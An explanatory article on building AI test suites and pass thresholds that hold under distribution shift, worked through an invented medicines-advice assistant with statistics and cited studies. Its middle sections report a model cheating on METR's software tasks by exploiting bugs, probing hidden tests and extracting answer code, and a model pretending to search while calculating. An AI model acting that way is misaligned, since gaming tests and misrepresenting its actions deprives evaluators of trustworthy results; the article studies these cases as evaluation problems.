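# Designing AI test suites and pass thresholds that hold when deployment inputs differ from those expected

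## Why a passed test may not hold in deployment

Before an organisation releases an AI model, it usually runs the model on a test suite, which is a collection of inputs and a way to judge whether each output is acceptable. If few enough outputs fail, the model passes. The organisation then treats the pass as evidence of how the model will handle the inputs users send after release, but those may differ from the test inputs in ways nobody foresaw. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers study how a model's performance changes when its inputs change, and decision theorists study how to choose when nobody can attach probabilities to the possible changes. Work from both fields can inform decisions about which inputs to test, how low a failure rate to demand, and which of two candidate models to release.

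### What a pass claims

When a model passes, testers infer from its failure rate on the suite that it will fail no more often than some tolerable rate on future inputs. The suite is meant to represent a reference distribution, which is a mix of inputs such as last year's customer questions in their usual proportions. The nominal failure rate, p, is the failure rate on the reference distribution, as estimated from the suite. The requirement, r, is the highest acceptable failure rate in deployment. The pass threshold, t, is the highest nominal failure rate at which the model still passes. An organisation that sets t equal to r assumes that deployment inputs will follow the reference distribution exactly.

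Machine-learning researchers call a version of this bet the IID assumption, which is that the data a model meets later are independent draws from the same distribution as the earlier data. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write that current models rely heavily on this assumption, and they describe real distribution shifts as "ubiquitous and unknown". They focus on shifts between training data and later data, but their definition applies equally to shifts between a test suite and deployment. A distribution shift is any difference between the reference distribution and the inputs met in deployment, where "distribution" covers the inputs and their correct answers together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a paper on monitoring models in use, also starts by observing that operators deploy models on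 the assumption that the distribution will stay the same.

Writers on measurement describe this issue in terms of validity. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) say that evidence has external validity if it extends to the people, circumstances, periods and workflows in which a system will operate. They add that predictive accuracy cannot substitute for external validity, because high accuracy in one setting is compatible with almost any level of performance in another.

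Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers the public's questions about medicines. The company counts an answer as a failure if a pharmacist would judge it wrong or unsafe, and requires a failure rate of at most 5%. Its testers sort requests into four groups, or strata.

| Stratum | Share of requests | Failure rate | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 70% | 1% | 0.7 points |
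| Drug interactions | 20% | 4% | 0.8 points |
| Children's doses | 8% | 10% | 0.8 points |
| Languages other than English | 2% | 20% | 0.4 points |
| All requests | 100% | | 2.7% |

The nominal failure rate is 2.7%, well within the requirement. The assistant gets one in five of the requests in the last row wrong, and these failures add little to the overall rate only because such requests are rare in the reference distribution.

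### Kinds of distribution shift

The overall failure rate in the bottom row of the table is a weighted average, p = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄, where w is a stratum's share of requests and f is its failure rate. A shift in inputs can change the weights, the failure rates or the set of strata.

A change in the weights alone can push the failure rate past the requirement. If the company launches the assistant in a region where a fifth of requests arrive in languages other than English, and the other strata keep their relative proportions, the failure rate rises to 5.9%, even though the assistant performs in every stratum exactly as it did in the tests. Researchers use the term covariate shift when the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not, and subpopulation shift when known groups grow or shrink. Testers who have a failure rate for each stratum can recompute p for any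 new mix. But each stratum's failure rate is itself an average, so recomputing p from the new shares would miss a change within a stratum, such as drug-interaction questions becoming harder while remaining 20% of traffic.

Real prompts differ across time periods and places. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared English-language prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They used a similarity score called MAUVE, on which values nearer to 0 mean that two bodies of text are less alike. Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places only 0.05. They then fine-tuned small open models on one slice of the prompts and compared them with models fine-tuned on the slice that matched the evaluation. The mismatched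 models lost 73% of these head-to-head comparisons on average, which suggests that one population of users is a poor substitute for another. A loss means that a language model acting as judge preferred the other answer, so 73% is not a failure rate, and the result may not apply well to large general-purpose models.

The right answers can also change while the questions stay the same. If a regulator issues a new warning about a common medicine, and a tenth of the previously correct interaction answers become wrong, the failure rate on interaction questions rises from 4% to 13.6%, and the overall rate from 2.7% to 4.6%. Monitoring only the incoming questions will not detect this change, which the machine-learning literature often calls concept drift.

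Test results often seem not to hold in hospitals, where the meaning of an input depends on how staff record it. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine clinical use at one large healthcare organisation. The models, their decision thresholds and their intended use stayed the same during the study, yet none of the four systems consistently maintained its validation performance. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies, often worsened before the systems' ability to rank patients did. The decline was more closely associated with changes in which data arrived, and when, than with changes in the patients. The study has a single author and uses anonymised systems and restricted data, so outsiders cannot easily check it, and the associations do not establish causes. Still, a team that tested only for changes in the patient population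 would have missed the more informative changes in the data.

Finally, the weighted average can gain new terms after deployment. Users may begin to send photographs of pill packets, or ask about a class of medicine that came on the market after the testers wrote the suite. These inputs add a fifth term, and the testers have measured neither its weight nor its failure rate. If 5% of traffic is new in this way and the assistant fails on all of it, the deployed failure rate is 0.95 × 2.7% + 0.05 × 100% = 7.6%. That is about one and a half times the rate its requirement allows, even though the assistant passed its tests by a comfortable margin.

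A shift is unanticipated if the test designers did not foresee its kind or its size. The obvious source is inputs of a kind the suite did not sample, though the suite can provide some indirect evidence about how common they are. An unanticipated shift can also occur when a familiar kind of input becomes far more common than anyone planned for.

### Why more tests do not help

Shift is easy to confuse with sampling error, the chance variation that comes from testing a finite number of inputs. Suppose the 2.7% came from 27 failures in 1,000 requests drawn at random from the reference distribution. Another 1,000 requests might have produced 22 failures, or 33. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), here about half a percentage point, which gives a rough 95% interval of 1.7% to 3.7%. With 10,000 tests the interval would be 2.4% to 3.0%, and with 100,000 it would be 2.6% to 2.8%.

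A larger test suite does not by itself correct for distribution shift. Suppose a system fails on 2.7% of the expected inputs. If 5% of deployed traffic is new and all of it fails, the deployed failure rate is 7.6%, and the gap of 4.9 points is the same however many tests were run. A very large suite may even do some harm, since it puts a narrow confidence interval around the wrong rate and readers tend to find narrow intervals reassuring. More tests help against shift only if they come from a new source, which changes the reference distribution as well as the sample size.

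NIST, the US standards institute, has published a statistical framework for AI evaluation that separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As the trade outlet Executive Gov summarises it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is estimated performance on a broader population of similar questions. The distinction is useful, and evaluators often blur it. But estimating generalized accuracy only accounts for chance in which questions were sampled from a population, and does not show whether users' questions will come from that population.

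### How much damage a small shift can do

To say how much a shift can cost, one needs a measure of its size. A standard choice is total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of inputs:

d(P, Q) = sup over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If P is the reference distribution and Q the deployment distribution, a distance of 0.05 means that no category of input, however defined, has gained or lost more than five percentage points of traffic.

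*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) is about definitions of general intelligence, but it uses this distance to prove a lemma that holds for any model that fails on at least one input. For every shift size η between 0 and 1, there is a deployment distribution within distance η of the reference distribution under which the model's failure rate is at least η.

To prove this, let F be the set of inputs on which the model fails, so that p = P(F), and pick any input x in F. Build Q by replacing a random share η of the traffic with copies of x. For any set A, the difference |P(A) − Q(A)| is η(1 − P(A)) if A contains x and ηP(A) if it doesn't. Both are at most η, so Q lies within distance η of P. The failure rate under Q is (1 − η)p + η = p + η(1 − p).

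There is also a ceiling. F is one of the sets that the definition of total variation ranges over, so Q(F) can exceed P(F) by at most η. In the worst case, then, a shift of size η adds almost exactly η to the failure rate. For the medicines assistant and a shift of 0.05, the construction in the proof gives 7.6% and the ceiling is 7.7%. (An adversary reaches the ceiling by displacing only requests that the assistant would have answered correctly.)

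The 7.6% failure rate assumes that all the displaced traffic goes to a single input on which the model is certain to fail. Real users are unlikely to do this, whether by accident or on purpose. If the displaced 5% went instead to the worst stratum in the table, where the assistant fails one time in five, the overall failure rate would be 3.6%. The gap between the two rates reflects what the testers don't know about the new traffic.

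The lemma also covers less than some of the language around it suggests. Majumdar's theorem applies only to shifts larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates, though Majumdar concludes from it that arbitrarily small shifts can destroy a model's claim to competence. The ceiling shows why some such condition is necessary. With p at 2.7% and r at 5%, no shift smaller than 2.3 points can push the assistant past its requirement, which is a simple way to express robustness as a number. But 2.3 points is only about one request in 43, and it would be hard to promise that less than that will change.

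### Cases where deployment was worse than the tests

The closest real counterpart to the medicines assistant comes from a randomised study of medical advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Participants, 1,298 people in the UK, were given written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked to name the conditions that might be involved and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

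The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People working with the same models did so in under 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the control group's.

The transcripts show roughly where that fall occurred. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. This part looks like distribution shift in the strict sense, because the tests had supplied a complete case description and the participants often did not. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. The rest of the fall came afterwards, when participants left out correct suggestions the model had made. Here the measure of success had changed from a good answer by the model to a good decision by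 the user, and reweighting the test inputs would not have revealed the problem.

The usual substitutes for human users would not have given much warning either. In several cases, models scored above 80% on multiple-choice exam questions matched to the scenarios, while participants scored below 20%. Simulated patients only weakly predicted the results for real people. The scenarios were staged and the models are now old, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for current systems. Participants did poorly because they described their problems incompletely. There is no obvious reason for that to stop with better models, although a model that asked better questions could reduce it.

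Some hospital prediction models have performed worse in deployment than their developer reported. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled outside evaluations of models sold by Epic, a large US supplier of health records systems. They compared AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, but outside studies covering 922,754 patients gave a pooled value of 0.65. In one of those studies, values ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The value for an end-of-life care index dropped from 0.89 to 0.76.

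But the company's deterioration index fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, so performance often falls in deployment, but not always. The sepsis model has also improved since. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 in four US health systems, again with large differences between institutions.

AUROC does not measure the failure rate, and a small change in a performance score can mean a large change in failures. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of software that detects bleeding in the brain, found that the sensitivity of commercial systems fell by 0.077, or 8.1% in relative terms, between controlled validation and clinical use. These figures imply a starting sensitivity of about 0.95, so the share of bleeds missed rose from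 about 5% to about 13%.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to predict how often a new language model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies that showed a given misbehaviour as the forecast of its rate in the released model. Across 60 comparisons, forecasts and outcomes correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate.

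The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the outcome was 35.2, about 21 times as many. A rate of 0.035% would meet a 5% limit but could easily exceed one set for rare and serious harms.

Williams and colleagues separated the error due to changed prompts from the error due to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in how tools behaved, and found that the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. A deployed model's input includes search results, files and system settings as well as the user's words, so a test suite can reproduce the words accurately and still get the rest wrong. Stale prompts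 also increased the average error across models, from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, when the researchers replaced recent conversations with older ones from WildChat.

### Risk and severe uncertainty

Whether any of these organisations could have worked out beforehand how likely such a shortfall was depends on whether they faced risk or severe uncertainty, a distinction that economists usually trace to Frank Knight's work in the 1920s. Under risk, a decision-maker does not know what will happen but knows the probabilities. Suppose the company behind the medicines assistant has records of many comparable launches. In nine out of ten, no new kind of request appeared. In the rest, new kinds made up 5% of traffic and the assistant failed on all of them. The company can then calculate an expected failure rate of 3.2% and a 10% chance of breaking its requirement, and decide whether to accept that chance.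 Sampling error is also a form of risk, since its size can be calculated from n using probability theory.

Under severe uncertainty the company has no such records. The product and its users are new, so both the 5% and the one-in-ten are guesses. The calculation would still give a precise answer, but the precision would come entirely from those guesses. Even so, there is a serious argument that a considered guess is better than none.

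Most real releases probably fall somewhere between the two. OpenAI's 60 comparisons give some idea of how far a forecast for the next similar model is likely to miss. However, they all concern successive versions of one chat product, and Williams and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence of robustness to step-changes in what a model can do. If the next version can place orders or operate a pharmacy's stock system, its launch is too different from the earlier ones for the old error rates to show how far its forecast is likely to miss.

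## Stating the claim and building the test suite

A company that cannot forecast what its users will send can still write down what it expects and build a suite that represents those expectations. Someone must decide which requests count before testers can sample them, and what a failure is before testers can score answers.

### Writing the claim

The claim should name the requests it covers, the definition of a failure, the tolerated failure rate and the period. For the medicines assistant, whose figures are all invented, it might read:

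> From 1 March to 31 August, the assistant will give wrong or unsafe answers to at most 5% of the questions about medicines that the public sends through the company's website. A pharmacist judges whether an answer is wrong or unsafe.

Mukundan and colleagues recommend a similar document, which they call a Validity Case, for institutions that use AI to make decisions about people. It links one claim to the evidence for it and the uses that evidence supports. It also states in advance what the institution will do if the evidence falls short, such as narrowing the use, gathering more evidence or withdrawing the claim. Companies would do well to agree on these consequences in advance too, since doing so is much harder when a launch date is close.

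The company could keep its promise about the assistant and still have a bad month. If the assistant failed on 2.7% of requests in five of the six months and on 15% in the other, with equal traffic in each, its average failure rate would be 4.75%, which is within the promised limit. A separate limit for each month would catch the bad one. The company must also decide whether to count failures by answer or by conversation. If the assistant fails on 2.7% of answers, independently each time, 12.8% of five-answer conversations would contain at least one bad answer.

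The tolerated rate needs a justification too. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft international standard for automated driving functions, uses an acceptance criterion to mark the point where risk stops being unreasonable. One of its examples is a limit of one accident per given number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The company could similarly start from the error rate of pharmacists who answer the same questions by telephone.

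In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also suggest human performance as a guide, but warn that the public may forgive machines less. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenfold improvement on human drivers would be nowhere near enough, because it would still mean 320 deaths a year in Germany. A single rate also counts a wrong storage temperature and a tenfold overdose for a child equally, so the company needs a separate, much lower limit for dangerous answers.

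The definition of failure can change the result more than any other part of the claim. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, met an extreme case in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

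METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. All three estimates come from the same data on the same model. The interval of 5 to 40 hours accounts for chance but not for the choice of scoring rule, so it contains neither of the other estimates.

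METR already had a standard rule, so it can't be accused of choosing one to suit the result. But fixing a rule beforehand does not guarantee a good measurement, and METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The estimate also depends on how many cheating attempts METR detects, and METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The medicines assistant's testers should therefore specify its instructions, tools and settings in the claim, along with the scoring rule.

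For the assistant, the replies that are hard to score are those that refer the user to a pharmacist without answering the question. Suppose that in 1,000 tests it gives 27 wrong or unsafe answers and refers another 60 users to a pharmacist. If the company counts referrals as passes, the failure rate is 2.7%. If it excludes them, the rate is 27/940, or 2.9%, and if it counts them as failures, the rate is 8.7% and the assistant misses its requirement. Under the claim as written, referrals pass, since they are neither wrong nor unsafe. But an assistant that referred every user would then pass with no failures, so the company should also limit how often the assistant refers questions it could have answered.

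Mistakes in applying the definition of failure also distort the measured failure rate, and adding test cases doesn't correct them. If the company replaced its pharmacists with an automated judge that missed half of all failures and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 2.7% would mean a true rate of 5.4%. Pharmacists should check a sample of the answers the judge accepted as well as those it rejected.

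### Describing the expected conditions

Engineers of automated vehicles use the term "operational design domain" (ODD) for the conditions in which a system should work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. Under the University of York's guidance on safety cases for autonomous systems, engineers define and validate a model of the operating domain, and then the scenarios within it, before they look for hazards.

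A system is easier to vouch for in a narrower domain, but only if it can tell when it has left that domain. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, a car that may drive itself only on certain roads must recognise those roads and disengage elsewhere, and its makers must show that this recognition is accurate enough.

The assistant's ODD might be typed questions from the public about medicines on sale in the country. Suppose again that 5% of traffic is of a new kind that the assistant always gets wrong. If it recognised four-fifths of those requests as outside its domain and referred the users to a pharmacist, its failure rate would fall from 7.6% to 3.6%, which would meet its requirement. The testers need to include requests from outside the domain to find out whether the assistant can do this. They also need to check how often it turns away requests from inside the domain.

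*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022), the final version of ISO's driving standard, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the designers specified the function badly or because it does not perform well enough. For example, a working camera system might misclassify a lorry as sky. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not deliberate abuse or cyberattacks.

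The standard divides situations according to whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For the medicines assistant, the four areas might look like this:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Storage questions that the assistant answers correctly in tests | A slang name for a painkiller that nobody tested but the assistant understands |
| Hazardous | Children's doses, where the assistant fails in 10% of tests | A new class of medicine that the assistant confuses with an older one |

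*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises how engineers should handle these areas. Engineers evaluate the risk from known hazardous situations directly, and change the function where that risk is too high. For unknown hazardous situations, they need statistical evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can gather some of this evidence by varying the features of a scenario, either systematically or at random. Before release, they also set up a process for monitoring vehicles in use. The size of an area represents the number of situations in it, so a small area can still account for most of the risk if its situations are common or the harm is severe.

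*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that this approach is original because it deals explicitly with situations that are both unknown and unsafe. Those situations are still hard to measure. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating test scenarios, notes that ISO 21448 suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk but none to determine how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that "hazardous behaviour" is a central term in ISO 21448, but neither that standard nor the related ISO 26262 defines it. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 therefore have to write their own definition of failure.

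Much of this also applies to a language model that does one job. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that people can anticipate the hazards of a system with a specific function by studying that function and its setting. Anticipating the hazards of a general-purpose model would require considering every function anyone might ask it to perform, in every setting. A narrow job also removes some hazards. For example, a model that advises on medicines never needs to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its builders can block such requests.

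The boundary of the domain is harder to enforce for language than for driving. A car can use a map and a clock to help establish that it is on a motorway in daylight. The assistant has to work out from the request itself whether it is within the domain, and it may misread the same requests that it would answer badly. Language also lacks a short list of measurable features, like speed, distance and rainfall in driving, that testers could vary until they had covered the range, so they can test only the topics and styles they have thought of.

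The line between hazardous and harmless situations also blurs because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question well one time and badly the next. Testers need a failure rate for each kind of request, and may have to repeat some requests to get one. Deliberate abuse needs a separate claim because attackers search for inputs that make the model fail, so the failure rate on typical requests is a poor guide to how often they will succeed. For a general-purpose model, it is probably most practical to write a separate claim for each important use and make no promise about the rest.

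### Sampling the expected requests

The core of the suite should be a random sample of expected requests, for instance from last year's logs, with every request equally likely to be chosen. This gives an unbiased estimate of p and a standard error. Questions that testers make up are not a random sample, however varied they look. Each case should also include whatever else the model will receive in use, such as earlier messages and search results, because differences in the environment caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts.

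A random sample tells testers little about rare requests. Of 1,000 cases, only about 20 will be in languages other than English. If the assistant fails on four of them, the estimated failure rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 44%. The testers can improve on this by taking extra cases from the rare strata and then giving each stratum its true weight in the overall estimate. If wᵢ is a stratum's share of requests, fᵢ its failure rate and nᵢ the number of cases drawn from it, then

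p = Σ wᵢfᵢ, with standard error √(Σ wᵢ²fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)/nᵢ).

The table compares two ways to divide 1,000 cases among the assistant's four strata. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Stratum | Cases in proportion to traffic | Standard error | Equal numbers of cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 700 | 0.38 | 250 | 0.63 |
| Drug interactions | 200 | 1.4 | 250 | 1.2 |
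| Children's doses | 80 | 3.4 | 250 | 1.9 |
| Languages other than English | 20 | 8.9 | 250 | 2.5 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.53 |

Equal numbers make the overall estimate only slightly worse, and they cut the standard error for languages other than English from 8.9 points to 2.5. The reweighting is essential because the equal design would produce about 87 failures in 1,000 cases, and a tester who divided 87 by 1,000 would report a failure rate of nearly 9% for an assistant whose true rate is 2.7%.

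The extra cases are most useful if the mix of requests changes. In the region where a fifth of requests arrive in languages other than English, the predicted failure rate is 5.9%. With proportional sampling, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from 2.3% to 9.5% and the company can't tell whether the assistant would meet its requirement. With equal numbers, the standard error is 0.66 points and the interval runs from 4.6% to 7.2%, which still includes 5% but is mostly above it.

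Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall estimate. It makes the number of cases in each stratum proportional to wᵢ√(fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)), which here means 495, 278, 170 and 57 cases and an overall standard error of 0.45 points. But the testers would need a fair idea of the failure rates before they started, and the allocation is best only for the reference distribution. Its standard error for languages other than English would be 5.3 points. A company that expects its traffic to change should prefer closer to equal numbers of cases in each stratum.

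Strata with few tasks also cause problems in well-known test suites. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer, which makes estimates in that range unstable. When METR discarded attempts in which the model had cheated, it had no data left for several of the informative long tasks, which is one reason the interval around the 71-hour estimate is very wide.

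The weights in stratified sampling have to come from traffic records or from a guess about future traffic. Testers also have to look for differences within a stratum, because its overall estimate won't show them. If 200 of the 250 cases in other languages were in Polish, the estimate for that stratum would mostly describe Polish. In practice, strata also overlap, as when a parent asks in Polish about a child's dose. Testers need a rule that assigns each such request to a single stratum, or the weights will add up to more than 100%.

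The US National Academies' research agenda *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) proposes data sets that take this idea further. The designers of each data set would divide the task into scenarios and record how severe the harm could be in each one. They would also supply a range of possible distributions over the scenarios, and developers would have to bring the risk below the tolerated level for every distribution in the range. The same requirement would suit a test suite, where each distribution could be the mix of requests in one region where the company might launch.

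### Adding other sources and variations

All the cases so far may come from one source and share its peculiarities. Mukundan and colleagues observe that when researchers randomly split one data set into training and test data, the same artefact can remain in both. Logs have the same weakness. For example, if the company's old website made users pick a medicine from a list, every name in the logs is spelled correctly, so no random sample from them, however large, will show how the assistant handles misspellings.

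Cases from other sources, such as transcripts of calls to a pharmacy or questions from another country, can expose this kind of dependence. Sources that reach different people are probably more useful than older logs from the same website, because Seegmiller and Preum found that prompts differed far more between places than between periods.

The testers should report a failure rate for each source. If the assistant fails on 4% of interaction questions from the website and 11% of those from the telephone line, the pooled rate depends on how many cases the testers happened to collect from each. The gap between the two rates is more informative because it shows that the failure rate for interactions depends on who is asking and how, but a third source's rate could still fall outside that range. Testers can also withhold one source to check the rest of the suite.

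Testers can also extend the suite by varying cases it already contains, changing one feature of a question at a time. For example, they might translate it, misspell the medicine or leave out the patient's age. If the answer goes from right to wrong, the change is the likely cause, although testers should repeat both versions to rule out chance. Participants in the study by Bean and colleagues often left out necessary information, so omissions are an obvious place to start. Vehicle engineers vary traffic scenarios in much the same way. ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), a standard for scenario-based testing, includes annexes on varying scenario parameters and on constrained random testing, which is meant to uncover unknown critical scenarios.

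*Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (Meng, 2026) tested a digital receptionist in the lobby of a financial institution with 27 questions, each asked in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The average score was 23.15 out of 24, but scores differed between languages on 14 of the 27 questions. On five of those the gap was at least three points, and the largest gap was nine. The automated judge's risk classifier also labelled some low-scoring answers "excellent". This was a small pilot by an author at a technology company, and some of the differences could be ordinary variation between answers or between the judge's scores. Still, an average over all 81 answers could not have revealed any of the gaps.

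Testing variations does not show how often the assistant will fail in use, because nobody knows how common each variation will be. It also gives a less precise estimate of the failure rate than testing the same number of independent cases. If each question appears in m versions and the outcomes for those versions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. With 100 questions in ten versions each and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 5.5, so the 1,000 cases give about as precise an estimate as 182 independent ones.

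Testers can also make only the changes they think of. The National Academies note that real shifts, such as a change in the weather, often do not correspond to any set of simple changes to an image. The equivalent for the assistant might be a health scare that alters what people ask, how worried they are and which rumours they repeat, all in the same week.

### What testing alone can establish

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants do not rely on tests alone, mainly because the failure rates they must demonstrate are so low. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, a catastrophic failure of an airliner must be rarer than about once in a billion hours of flight. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about one half. To see why, let q be the probability of failure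 in any hour and treat all values of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. The chance is then

∫(1 − q)²ⁿ dq ÷ ∫(1 − q)ⁿ dq = (n + 1)/(2n + 1) ≈ 1/2.

Claiming even odds that the system will survive a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing. That would take about 115,000 years with one copy of the system, and more than a century with 1,000 copies.

Checking a limit such as one failure in a thousand takes a manageable number of tests, but the conditions for a valid result are still demanding. The testers must draw cases at random from an accurate description of how people will use the system, and run them in an environment that reproduces the real one. The judge must be right about each outcome, and the future must resemble the past. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that typical benchmarking of AI systems is not statistically valid testing. The National Academies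 find major gaps in the science and practice of test and evaluation, in part because machine-learning researchers usually measure only a model's accuracy on its task. They add that designers can find it hard to anticipate how novelty will enter a system's environment.

There is still a good case for testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby themselves emphasise. The one-in-two result holds only if nobody knows anything else about the system. Suppose engineers have studied its design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 10n hours without failing is at least 96%, even under the least favourable assumption about the faults it might contain. Statisticians call this worst-case reasoning conservative Bayesian inference. Without the prior confidence, and with all failure probabilities equally likely beforehand,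 the chance is about 9%.

Engineers can then build confidence in stages. If an aircraft system will run for 100,000 hours across the fleet in its first year, they need to vouch only for those hours before release, and 10,000 hours of testing may be enough. The first year's operation supplies evidence for the second year. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles, objects to this method when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is good prior reason for confidence. He also points out that early users bear more of the risk.

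This reasoning does not help the medicines assistant much. Nobody can inspect a language model closely enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults, and this one has already failed 27 times in 1,000 tests. But the assistant's requirement is far less strict than an airliner's. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing could be adequate for AI systems that pose no immediate threat to life or critical assets, if the testing's assumptions are justified. The main alternative is a mathematical proof that the model meets its specification, but the National Academies judge that existing verification methods cannot scale to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such assistants. OpenAI's forecasts also suggest that a sample of real conversations can predict even quite rare failures when the next model resembles the last.

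The company can therefore reasonably support its 5% claim with tests, as long as users' requests resemble the ones it sampled. It could not use tests to support a promise that no more than one answer in a million will recommend a dangerous dose for a child, because that would take millions of cases without a single failure. For such limits, Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards, which are separate, simpler components that check the AI system's output while it runs. An ordinary program could check every dose in an answer against a table of safe maximums and block any that were too high. But the program would first have to identify the medicine, the dose and the child's age correctly from free text, and if it used another language model to do so, the company would have to show that this model was reliable too.

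## Estimating what the test suite misses

Before launch, the medicines company's testers can estimate how much traffic belongs to kinds of request that their sample missed. They can also keep one source of requests out of the suite and check whether the suite predicts the results on that source. Once real requests arrive, they can try to predict the failure rate before a pharmacist has judged any answers, and later compare their predictions with the failures pharmacists find. All four checks depend on assumptions that can fail without visible signs.

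### Counting the kinds of request seen once

Suppose testers sort 1,000 logged requests into narrow kinds, such as questions about drinking alcohol with a particular antibiotic, and 20 of those kinds occur exactly once. The testers can estimate the share of traffic that belongs to kinds missing from the sample with the Good–Turing formula N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the sample size. Here the estimate is 20/1,000, or 2%.

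This works because each request can be compared with the other 999 as if it had arrived after them. For 20 of the 1,000 requests, the rest of the sample contains no other request of the same kind, so 2% were new, and the next request should be new about as often. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) points out that their estimator needs no assumption about how common the different kinds are.

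The estimate assumes that requests are independent draws from a mix that stays the same. If one user sends an unusual question three times in a row, that kind of question no longer counts as seen only once, so the estimate falls even though the traffic is just as varied. Testers can avoid this by counting a user's repeated questions once.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. It would be close to 100% if every distinct wording were its own kind, because nearly all requests would be one-offs, and zero if the testers used only their four strata. A sensible rule is to group requests that the assistant would probably handle in the same way, but testers have to judge which requests those are, so two careful testers could get quite different estimates from the same logs.

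With 1,000 requests, chance variation is a smaller problem. If another 10 kinds occurred twice, the approximate standard error would be √(20 + 2 × 10)/1,000, or 0.6 points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, which means a typical error of 2.5 points for 1,000 requests. However, that worst case involves far more kinds that occur only once than this sample has.

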